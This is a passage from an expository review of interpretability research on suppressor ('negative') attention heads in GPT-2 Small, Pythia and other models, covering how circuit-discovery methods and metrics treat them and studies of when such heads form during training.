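| +3, +2, +1 | 6 | 171% | 2.5 |
| +3, +2, −1.5 | 3.5 | 100% | 0 |

The circuit with one component is closer to the model than the circuit with all three positive ones. Adding a helpful component makes the match worse because the circuit has no negative component to offset it. The last circuit matches the model exactly even though it omits the +1 and −1 components, because those two cancel.

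Similar cancelling errors probably helped the naive circuit match the model. Removing only the two negative heads from the full circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, about 0.5 above the model's. The naive circuit omits those two heads as well as the eight backup heads, two induction heads and one duplicate token head, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. With the negative heads gone, the other eleven heads must have added roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so leaving them out approximately offset the increase from removing the negative heads.

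The completeness test shows that the naive circuit lacks backup heads. When the name movers are removed from both the model and the naive circuit, the model's backup heads take over, but the circuit has no other heads to copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that after removing random sets or whole classes of heads, the model often performed much better than the naive circuit, while the full circuit stayed close to the model. However, their greedy search found sets whose removal produced similarly large discrepancies for both circuits, so the full circuit is a better account of the model but is still incomplete.

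Completeness adds information only when components interact. In the five-component example, the contributions add up, so removing K subtracts the same amount from the circuit and the model, and the gap between them is the same for every K. The circuit of +3, +2 and −1.5 would therefore pass every completeness test as well as the faithfulness test.

### What ACDC deletes

Finding the 26 heads took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated part of it with an algorithm, ACDC. ACDC starts with the whole network and moves back from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges, which are connections from other components, one at a time by replacing what the edge carries with its value on a corrupted sentence. If the output gets worse by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently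 deletes the edge.

Whether a negative head can survive this depends on what counts as worse. If the measure is the logit difference, the rule is

delete the edge if (logit difference before) − (logit difference after) < τ

Deleting a name mover's edge lowers the logit difference, so the edge stays if the fall is large enough. Deleting a negative head's edge raises the logit difference. The fall is then negative, which is below any positive threshold, so the edge is removed however strong the head is. As a result, Conmy and colleagues found no negative name movers at any threshold with this measure. Some of the circuits they found by optimising the logit difference had a logit difference above 15 on the Mary-and-John task, while the whole model had 4.11 on the sentences they used.

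Their main version of ACDC uses the KL divergence from the model's original predictions:

delete the edge if D(M‖C without the edge) − D(M‖C) < τ

Here a change in the output counts against deleting an edge even if it favors the correct answer. Yet with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit and none of them negative. It found the negative heads when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.00398. By then the circuit had 443 of the network's 32,923 edges and included many heads the original study had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues treat these as extraneous, although some could be real parts of the mechanism that the manual search missed.

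The order of deletion may be one reason the threshold had to be so low. If ACDC has already deleted the component that contributes +1 in the example, the total is 2.5. Deleting the −1 component then brings the total back to 3.5, which moves the circuit's output closer to the model's, so the deletion looks harmless. In GPT-2 Small, ACDC considers the heads in layer 11 before it reaches head 10.7. By then it may have deleted edges from several backup heads, which would make a suppressor easier to delete in the same way.

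Conmy and colleagues tried two other rules based on the logit difference. The first kept an edge only if deleting it moved the circuit's logit difference further from the model's. This rule was unstable, and the circuit's logit difference could range from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run. Whenever it was higher than the model's, ACDC discarded helpful components it would otherwise have kept.

The second rule kept any edge whose removal changed the logit difference by more than τ in either direction. This should preserve negative heads, but the rule recovered the known circuit even less well than the ordinary logit-difference rule.

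The researchers compared measures using the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the probability that a method ranks an edge from the known circuit above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Mary-and-John task, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with the logit difference. Wang and colleagues identified the known circuit by hand, so these scores partly measure agreement with their choices.

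### Signs in attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of all the edges at once with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching, gives each edge the score

score = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient of the logit difference

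Each edge's score is a linear estimate of how much the logit difference would change if the edge carried its corrupted value. The method ranks edges by the absolute value of this score, so an edge from a negative head whose corruption is estimated to raise the logit difference by 1 ranks as high as an edge from a name mover whose corruption is estimated to lower it by 1.

Syed and colleagues found that on the Mary-and-John task, edges from name movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them hurts the answer, while edges from negative name movers mostly had positive scores. A researcher can therefore choose edges by the absolute value of their scores and use the sign to identify likely suppressors.

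The method can't use KL divergence. The intact model's KL divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero.

The linear estimates are also rough. On a task that involved completing Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of actual patching. Even so, on two of three tasks the method did better than ACDC at recovering the circuits researchers had found by hand.

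Taking absolute values stops negative effects from cancelling positive ones only if it happens before the effects are summed. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that automatic methods commonly sum an edge's scores over all token positions first. An edge that scores +1 at one position and −1 at another then totals 0.

They measured the problem in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task by ranking the edges in two ways. One ranking took the absolute value at each position before summing, and the other summed over positions first. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when a single method was used on different subsets of the data. For the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

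Haklay and colleagues instead score each position separately. To handle sentences of different lengths, they group tokens into labelled spans, such as the subject, and treat each span as one position. But the method adds signed scores within each span and averages them over sentences, so positive and negative scores can still cancel at both steps.

A suppression head's scores are especially likely to cancel when averaged across sentences, because lowering a word's logit helps when the word is wrong and hurts when it is right. If a head raises the logit difference by 1 in half the sentences and lowers it by 1 in the rest, its average score is 0, while the average of its absolute scores is 1. The negative name movers' scores are less likely to cancel on the Mary-and-John task, because their direct effect comes at the final "to" and mostly disfavors the correct name.

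### Inhibition through attention

Gradient scores can also undervalue heads that help by turning attention away from a wrong answer. Syed and colleagues found that scores for edges from the S-inhibition heads centred on zero. Yet removing all four heads from the isolated circuit almost eliminates its preference for "Mary".

The attention softmax can produce such a mismatch. Suppose a name mover would split its attention equally between the two names, but the S-inhibition heads lower John's attention score by 4. "Mary" then gets 98.2% of the attention. Raising John's score slightly from there reduces Mary's share at a rate of 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018 per unit. A linear estimate therefore predicts that undoing the inhibition would reduce Mary's share by 4 × 0.018, or about 7 percentage points. The share would actually fall by about 48 points, from 98% to 50%.

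Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, address a closely related problem they call attention self-repair. If two positions hold the same information and share a head's attention, lowering one position's score shifts attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. Lowering both would change it. This happens inside one attention head, unlike the self-repair in which later heads respond to an ablation.

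They show that the gradient for the attention score of position j is

s_j × sum over k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

where s_k is the attention weight on position k and g_k measures how much that weight affects the output. The gradient is close to zero when all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally. It is also close to zero when one position has nearly all the weight, as in the example with 98% on "Mary".

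Their method, GIM, makes the attention weights more even by recalculating them at a higher softmax temperature, but only while computing gradients. At the temperature of 2 they used, the product of the two weights in the example rises from 0.018 to 0.105. GIM also holds layer normalization fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. It should give heads like the S-inhibition heads more credit, although its overall benchmark scores don't show how much more.

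GIM assumes that a disturbance changes all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive because some disturbances change only one of them.

### Finding heads without scoring the answer

*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* avoids the choice of measure by comparing the heads' outputs on sentences with a repeated name, which have a correct answer, and sentences with three different names, which don't. For each head and sentence, the method records which autoencoder feature is most active. A head scores highly if many of its features appear only in the sentences that have an answer.

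This score doesn't depend on whether the head raises or lowers "Mary", which explains how the method could find both 10.7 and 11.10. The method takes seconds on GPT-2 Small, where ACDC can take hours.

The method does not show how a head affects the answer, so a researcher would still need direct logit attribution or patching to learn that head 10.7 is a suppressor. A head's output can also differ between the two kinds of sentence without affecting the prediction, which may be why the method selected 40 heads instead of 26.

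When the other 104 heads were set to their outputs on sentences with the names swapped, the 40-head circuit had a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the whole model. The paper gives 4.11 for the original 26-head circuit, but Conmy and colleagues report 3.24 for that circuit and 4.11 for the whole model on their own sentences. The matching 4.11s could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the paper's figure is weak evidence that the original circuit has a larger logit difference than the model.

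### Rewarding help or rewarding a match

By 2025, researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted every component with a measurable effect, whether it helped or not. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that both aims are valid and score them separately. Both scores begin with

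f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated network has f = 0, and one that matches the model has f = 1. In the autoencoder study, replacing every head's output with its value on the swapped sentences gave −3.55. The 40-head circuit therefore had f = (3.62 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 1.01.

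A circuit-finding method usually ranks edges, and researchers then choose how many to keep. To avoid depending on that choice, the benchmark measures circuits of many sizes. If C_k is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the edges, the scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the ideal integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero. The benchmark estimates both from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

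The five-component example shows how the scores differ. Suppose the components are equal in size and the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0. One method adds them in order of signed contribution, and the other in order of absolute contribution.

| Components included | Signed order adds | f | Absolute order adds | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.86 | +3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | +2 | 1.43 | +2 | 1.43 |
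| 3 | +1 | 1.71 | −1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.43 | +1 | 1.29 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1.00 | −1 | 1.00 |
| CPR | | 1.19 | | 1.01 |
| CMD | | 0.44 | | 0.27 |

The signed order does better on CPR because it adds the suppressors last, while the absolute order does better on CMD because it adds the stronger suppressor early enough to offset +2. Edin and colleagues likewise kept the signs of the scores for CPR and used absolute values for CMD in their comparison.

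CPR suits a researcher who wants to know what produces a behaviour, perhaps to strengthen or remove it. Suppressors don't produce the behaviour, so including them would only make the list longer. Arora and colleagues made a similar choice in 2026 when they kept only neurons with positive scores. But a circuit with a high CPR behaves differently from the model. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma 2 2B, GIM reached a CPR of 3.54, which means its circuits' average improvement over the empty circuit was more than three times the model's.

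CMD suits a researcher who wants to explain what the model outputs, including its mistakes and its confidence. In the example, the three positive components alone would make "Mary" about 400 times as probable as "John". The model makes it only 33 times as probable, and an explanation that omits the suppressors can't account for the difference.

The choice of metric changes which method looks best. On GPT-2 Small's Mary-and-John task, exact patching of each edge had a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.30. Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges it can drop without changing the model's behaviour, had almost the same CMD, 0.03, but a CPR of only 0.97. It is trained to preserve the balance between helpful and harmful components, so it does not get the higher CPR given to circuits that outperform the model.

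CMD can nonetheless penalise a method for correctly finding a negative component. In the example, a circuit with only +3 has f = 0.86, which is 0.14 from a match. Adding −1.5, the strongest suppressor, lowers f to 0.43 and increases the distance to 0.57, even though the circuit now contains more of the real mechanism. CMD can also reward a poor ranking. The order +3, +1, −1, +2, −1.5 puts two of the three strongest components last, yet it has the same CMD as the absolute order, 0.27.

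In a large network, the penalty for adding a suppressor early would usually be small. CMD gives equal weight to equal ranges of k, so circuits with up to 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the range. CMD therefore also gives little information about the circuits small enough for people to study.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had specified, so the true edges were known. They then measured how well each method separated those edges from the rest, giving credit for a true edge whatever its sign. Exact edge patching, which had the best CMD on GPT-2 Small, scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. A gradient-based method scored 0.81.

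Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered because they could only run it on fewer examples. They add that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when several change together. The two results show that a method can find a circuit that closely matches one model's output and still fail to find another model's known circuit. Because the results come from different models, they don't show that CMD ranked the methods wrongly on GPT-2 Small.

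### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem with testing edges separately to how components combine. They divide a circuit into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate receives a separate contribution from each input.

Noising a normal run and denoising a corrupted one reveal different gates, and faithfulness and completeness require different edges.

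| Gate | Inputs noising can find | Inputs denoising can find | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All | Some or none | All | One |
| OR | Some or none | All | One | All |
| ADDER | All | All | All | All |

Most circuit-finding methods use noising, so they tend to miss redundant inputs to OR gates. Backup heads are a natural example. The input a method keeps can depend on the order in which it tests edges, so repeated runs may give different circuits.

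Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. To check the labels in GPT-2 Small, they removed one or two edges from each gate. Removing a second edge made little difference to AND gates, which had already failed after losing one. OR gates changed little after losing one edge, and ADDER gates changed much more after losing two edges than after losing one.

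The combined circuits were more complete than circuits of the same size from noising alone, and they varied less between runs. The two kinds were about equally faithful, as the table implies, because faithfulness needs only one input to each OR gate. On the Mary-and-John task, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. The labels are reliable only if the two procedures produce circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will appear in only one of them and get the wrong label.

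Suppression fits this scheme awkwardly because none of the gates includes NOT. A head that writes against "Mary" can count as an ADDER input with a negative contribution, but the scheme has no gate for one component keeping another from acting, as in double prevention. If corrupting the blocker ruins the answer and restoring the blocker alone does not bring the answer back, the method will label it an AND input. This label correctly indicates that the answer needs the blocker, but not that the blocker works by inhibiting another component.

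Removing only one of the two negative heads has little effect, so they behave somewhat like an OR gate for suppression. This may be another reason that ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, needed such a low threshold.

Chen and colleagues also measure completeness differently from Wang and colleagues. They remove the circuit from the model and take a larger change in the output as a sign of a more complete circuit. In the five-component example, removing all five components leaves a logit difference of 0. Removing only the three positive ones leaves −2.5, so the model favours "John". By this measure, the circuit without suppressors looks more complete than the circuit with all five components. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the circuit without suppressors is incomplete by 2.5 for every choice of K.

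## Why models learn to suppress

Methods for finding circuits can show that a head suppresses a word, but not why training produced the head. Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that negative heads hedge against mistakes. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues proposed three explanations and suggested a test for each.

| Explanation | What suppression corrects | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Guesses that get nearly all the probability | As the head forms, check whether it helps most where the model was almost certain of a wrong word |
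| Naive copying | Earlier heads that copy words too readily | Check whether the head forms while other heads are learning to copy |
| Shared embeddings | A built-in tendency to repeat the current token | Early in training, check whether tokens usually attend to themselves |

Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. According to the naive-copying explanation, early heads could learn to copy words on that basis alone, and later heads could learn to remove the copies that don't fit, such as the second "love" in "All's fair in love and love".

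McDougall and colleagues warn that the main way a head helps a trained model may not be the reason it formed. For example, head 10.7 suppresses variants of a word as well as the word itself, but it may have started suppressing the variants only after it formed.

Evidence from the finished model can also fit every explanation. For example, head 10.7 has little effect on function words such as "of" and "the". These words have shorter unembedding vectors than average in GPT-2 Small, which may make the model less confident about them and also makes it less likely to repeat them. One "of" in a text doesn't make another more likely, so copying it in early heads wouldn't improve the model's predictions.

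### What extra confidence gains and costs

The overconfidence explanation depends on how confidence affects the training loss. Suppose only two words are possible and the model gives one a logit d higher than the other. The loss is ln(1 + e^−d) if the higher-scoring word is right, and d more than that if it is wrong.

| Lead in logits | Probability of the favourite | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
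|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.00 |

Raising the lead from 0 to 2 reduces the average loss if the favourite is right more than 72% of the time. Raising it from 4 to 6 lowers the loss by only 0.016 when the favourite is right but increases it by 1.98 when the favourite is wrong, so the average loss falls only if the favourite is right more than 99.2% of the time.

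McDougall and colleagues tested whether head 10.7 curbs this kind of confidence by calculating the entropy of GPT-2 Small's predictions with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, which concentrates probability on fewer words. Head 10.7 raises it the most, and the other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10, also raise it noticeably.

They also measured calibration, which is how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Their overconfidence score is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for a model that is always certain. Most heads raise the score, but head 10.7 lowers it. They also report that removing the head's direct effect takes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This seems backwards, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Perhaps they meant that adding the head has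 this effect.

McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect on confidence may be incidental. Any head that lowers the probability of words the model already favours tends to flatten its predictions, regardless of why the head formed. The measurements also come from the fully trained model, so they don't show whether GPT-2 Small was overconfident when the head was forming.

Overconfidence alone doesn't explain why the head acts only on words from the text, either, since entropy neurons can make a model less confident about every word. A head that suppresses only copied words makes more sense if copying is the main source of the overconfidence, and in that case the first two explanations are largely the same.

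Both explanations must also account for why the copying heads don't learn to write less. One possibility is that several heads copy the same word, and heads in the same layer can't read one another's output. A head in a later layer can read their combined output and correct it.

### Shared embeddings and dropout

In models like GPT-2, which share one matrix for embedding and unembedding, the starting vector for "love" raises the logit of "love" as the next word. A head could cancel this by attending from "love" to itself and suppressing it.

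But McDougall and colleagues found copy suppressors in Pythia, which has no shared matrix, so sharing one can't be the only reason suppression heads form. It could still strengthen them, although the models with the strongest suppressors also differ from Pythia in other ways.

Dropout is another possible cause. If it led a model to learn spare copying heads, those heads might together copy too strongly when all were active, and a suppressor could correct the excess. But suppressors also formed in Pythia, which was trained without dropout.

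In the 2024 revision of their paper, McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppressors in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These heads had much smaller direct effects, which the researchers take as a sign that models with more heads spread suppression across them. Whatever favours suppression during training evidently also affects larger models.

### A period when Pythia prefers the wrong name

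The naive-copying explanation can be tested by looking at when different heads form during training. The Pythia models suit this test because EleutherAI released checkpoints (saved copies of each model) from throughout training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked several kinds of head across these checkpoints in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy suppression heads appeared over the same period, at varying speeds and strengths.

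This fits the prediction only loosely. Pythia's checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the whole period covers only a few checkpoints. Two kinds of head could also appear together without one being a response to the other.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, examined the same period more closely and found that the models first get worse at the Mary-and-John task. They measured accuracy as the share of sentences in which the model scores "Mary" above "John", so guessing would give 50%. In the model with 160 million parameters, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and later rose to almost 100%. Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

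The dip is easy to reproduce. Nine other training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights all fell below 50%, to an average of 27.7%. With new names and sentence templates, the figure was 34.2%. In 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, "Mary" or its equivalent won only 2.9% of the time.

At this stage, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. Its top prediction was some other token in 98.67% of the sentences, so the dip shows only which of two unlikely names was more probable.

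### Copying heads without a suppressor

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin took the 160M model's checkpoint with the lowest accuracy and replaced the output of each of its 144 heads. They kept the 21 heads whose replacement raised the probability of "Mary" and improved its score relative to both "John" and an unrelated name. Then, on new sentences, they replaced all 21 outputs at the final "to" with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated, which raised the logit difference by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410M model and by 0.38 in the 1B model.

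This shows that the heads hurt the answer, but not that they copy. To test for copying, the researchers replaced only the information that the heads carried from the first "John" with information from a sentence that had a different name there. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by 2.3, so the heads were copying whichever name was in that position.

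The researchers also compared the 21 heads with 200 sets of heads from the same layers that had similar attention and output. None of these sets raised the logit difference by more than 0.06, while the selected heads raised it by 1.09 on the same sentences. But in a second 160M model with more frequent checkpoints, the best of the 200 sets did almost as well as the selected heads (0.316 against 0.319).

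Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the main suppressor in the fully trained models. They chose the head whose replacement most reduced the preference for "Mary", and checked that it attended to the second "John" and wrote against it. In the 160M model this is head 8.9, which gives the second "John" 93% of its attention. Replacing its output cuts the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13.

At step 2,000, the model already contained heads that copied "John", but head 8.9, which would later suppress "John", was nearly inactive. It gave the second "John" only 0.88% of its attention and had almost no direct effect on the "John" logit. By step 3,000, as accuracy began to recover, the head's attention to that token had jumped to 85%.

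This comparison follows a single head backwards from the end of training, but a different head could have been suppressing "John" earlier. Tigges and colleagues found that heads in Pythia 160M sometimes stop performing a function while others take it over. Comparing groups of heads reduces this concern. In the model with frequent checkpoints, the copying heads did measurable harm from step 1,800, while a group of 15 suppressors started to help measurably only at step 6,000. But the researchers chose these suppressors from the finished model too, so they could still have missed a temporary one.

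### Transplanting a mature suppressor

If the early model predicts "John" partly because it lacks a suppressor, adding one should improve its accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by copying the suppressor's weights from the fully trained model into the same head at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, leaving the other heads and layers unchanged.

| | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
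|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | 8.9 | 12.12 | 11.0 |
| Its early attention to the second "John" | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Early accuracy | 31.7% | 29.3% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy with the transplant | 68.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Early logit difference | −0.75 | −0.70 | −0.54 |
| Logit difference with the transplant | 0.85 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| Logit difference after full training | 3.79 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Share of the gap closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

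Transplanting one head was enough to make each early model prefer the correct name on average. The transplanted head computes its output from the early model's own residual stream, so that stream must already contain much of the information the head needs, but the early model lacked a head with the weights to use it.

Transplanting eight other mature heads at once closed −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap in the three models, so mature weights don't help in general. This control is somewhat easy to beat, because it excludes the 20 heads that most strongly promote the correct name, which also help. In the 410M model, transplanting eight of them along with the suppressor raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%.

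In another control, the researchers inserted the output of a single head instead of copying weights. The output that the mature suppressor produces on the same sentence raised the early 160M model's logit difference by 0.58, compared with 0.01 for another head with an output of similar size. In the 410M model, the suppressor's output raised it by 0.75 and the other head's lowered it by 0.35.

The early head differs from the mature one in more than how strongly it writes. When the researchers multiplied its output by 16 in the 160M model, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%. Training also had to change where the head attends and what it writes.

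### GPT-2, OLMo and other tasks

Dahiya and Blondin repeated parts of this work in two GPT-2 Small models that Stanford trained independently. At step 1,500, both models gave the repeated name a higher logit than the correct one. Replacing the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name raised the logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) by 1.12 in one model and 1.47 in the other, so information about the repetition was pushing both models toward the wrong name. By the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by more than 4.

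In each of these models, the researchers also chose the head whose replacement most reduced the final preference for the correct name. Replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 and 1.51 at the end of training, but had almost no effect at step 1,500. This matches the order in Pythia. However, replacing a name mover could also cause a large fall, and the paper describes the chosen GPT-2 heads only by this effect, without the attention and output measurements it gives for Pythia.

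There is less evidence from OLMo-1B, an open model from a third family. At an early checkpoint, its accuracy was 43.7%, and replacing its internal state at the second mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by only 0.04. After full training, the same replacement lowered it by 5.14. The information at that position had evidently gone from slightly harmful to essential, but the experiment doesn't identify any copying or suppressing heads.

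A similar dip appeared in a factual task. Each prompt states the capitals of two countries, and the model must then repeat the first capital, so the second competes with the right answer. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 8.3% and later recovered to 91.7%. A head that lowers the competing answer in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. The model showed no such reversal when choosing between singular and plural verbs, so the pattern is not a general feature of learning.

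### What the order of events supports

The order of events fits the naive-copying explanation well. Copying heads did harm first, a suppressor developed as the models recovered, and adding the suppressor early undid much of the harm. The overconfidence explanation fits these sentences less well. When accuracy was lowest, the wrong name had an average probability of only 2.4%, far below the range in which extra confidence stops helping. But the heads formed in response to all the training text, and the model may have been much more confident about copied words in other parts of it.

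It is also uncertain whether these suppressors are copy suppressors like head 10.7. Dahiya and Blondin selected them by their behaviour on one task rather than on ordinary text. After full training, the model predicts "Mary", yet head 8.9 attends to "John". Tigges and colleagues suggest that the input to Pythia's suppression heads already strongly favours both names, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs more often.

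Head 8.9 could instead respond to the repetition itself. When the researchers replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second mention fell from 93% to 68%. Either account could explain this drop, because removing the signs of repetition could also change which names the earlier heads copy. A more direct test would be to remove the copying heads' output and see whether head 8.9 still attends to "John".

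Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once other heads have made "John" a candidate, or the order may reflect how often copying gives the right answer in the training data. Their experiments with small models give the second explanation some support. In one, a two-layer transformer reads three symbols. In 90–98% of the examples, the right answer is the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol repeats the first and the right answer is the middle one. All ten models they trained fell below chance on the rarer examples, as expected if the models first learned the common rule and applied it to every example.

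Making the exception more common in the training data can remove the dip. In larger models trained on Wikipedia text mixed with sentences like the Mary-and-John example, accuracy on unfamiliar names fell below 50% and then recovered to about 90% when those sentences made up 5% or 15% of the sequences. At 30%, accuracy was already above 50% at the first test after training began. These experiments didn't trace copying or suppression heads, so they explain how such a dip can arise but not how the heads form.

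To establish that suppression is a response to copying, researchers would have to change how copying develops and see what happens to the suppressors. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, while studying a different question. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the same way as Pythia, but ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. For example, if "Barack Obama" had already appeared, they ignored the loss on "Obama" after a second "Barack". This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

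The model became much worse at copying, with 66% lower accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences than an ordinarily trained model. Yet suppression seemed to become more common. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly where an induction head would, six suppressed the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model.

So suppressors can form without strong copying heads to correct. The altered loss also favors suppression. At every position that still counted toward the loss, any token that had followed the current one earlier was a wrong answer, so lowering its probability could only reduce the loss. Naive copying may still explain suppressors in ordinary training, where repeating an earlier pair is often right and the model copies far more. The six heads may also be literal anti-induction heads, which suppress the token that followed the current one earlier whether or not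 the model was already predicting it.

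## When suppressors work against the correct answer

Training lowers a model's average loss across all its text, so a head can remain even if it hurts performance on some tasks. The negative name movers narrow the gap between "Mary" and "John", but GPT-2 Small still ranks "Mary" higher in nearly every sentence. Later studies looked for components that cause a model to answer incorrectly. Most measured the gap between the scores of the right answer and a wrong one, so a component that lowers the right answer's score can look the same as one that raises the wrong answer's.

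### Copying false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models labelled examples and then a new item to classify. The labels were right in one version and consistently swapped in another, so that every vegetable might be labelled "sport". With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with the swapped labels than with the right ones.

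With the logit lens, accuracy was similar for the two versions up to about layer 13, then fell for the one with swapped labels. On all but one dataset, stopping after layer 16 gave higher accuracy than running the whole model. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. Attention heads were mostly responsible. Zeroing those after layer 16 raised average accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.6%, while zeroing the MLPs raised it only to 38.0%.

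The researchers then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new item. They call these false induction heads. They used a toy dataset to choose the five clearest cases in GPT-J, then zeroed those heads on 14 other datasets. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and reduced accuracy only a little when the labels were correct.

These heads do harm by copying false labels. On the toy dataset, they raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Lowering the correct label's logit could contribute to that difference, but copying is a much more likely explanation because the heads attend to the false labels. A negative name mover instead attends to the right answer and lowers its logit. A copy suppressor might help with the swapped labels by suppressing the false label that the model is about to repeat from the text.

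Whether the false induction heads make a mistake is also debatable, because someone who labels every vegetable "sport" may want the pattern continued. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a similar case, addition in which every example answer is off by one, and related the heads responsible to false induction heads. The paper argues that in both cases the model first works out an ordinary answer and then infers a second step from the examples.

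### Heads that interfere

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) searches for harmful heads without assuming what they might do. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the gates together to maximize the probability of the target text. Because a head with no effect could end up with any gate value, the researchers fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0.

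| Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Facilitating |
| Low | Low | Interfering |
| High | Low | Irrelevant |

Nam and colleagues ran this analysis ten times for each of four Llama 3 models on mathematics, syntax and commonsense questions. Depending on the model and task, between 14% and 59% of heads interfered in at least one run, but at most 1.3% did so in all ten. They conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

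Suppose two heads each lower an overrated word's score by 1, and the best prediction requires lowering it by exactly 1. One run may keep the first head and shut off the second, and another may do the opposite. Each head counts as facilitating in one run and interfering in the other, although its output is the same in both. Some of the variation may also be noise in the fitting, and agreement in all ten runs is a strict requirement.

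A head can interfere with the correct answer without being a suppressor, since copying a wrong answer also makes the right one less probable. The same ambiguity applies to the heads that Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) gated in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* to reduce confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The team looked for heads that support the model's confident wrong answers and heads that don't support its confident right ones, then switched off the highest-scoring heads, typically six to eight. This improved calibration in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without a substantial loss of accuracy.

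But the first group promotes wrong answers, and the second may include heads that do nothing. Ren and colleagues label heads "interfering" using a formula that picks out the heads Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. Their results show that removing some heads can reduce overconfidence, but they provide little evidence about suppression.

### Writers and cancellers

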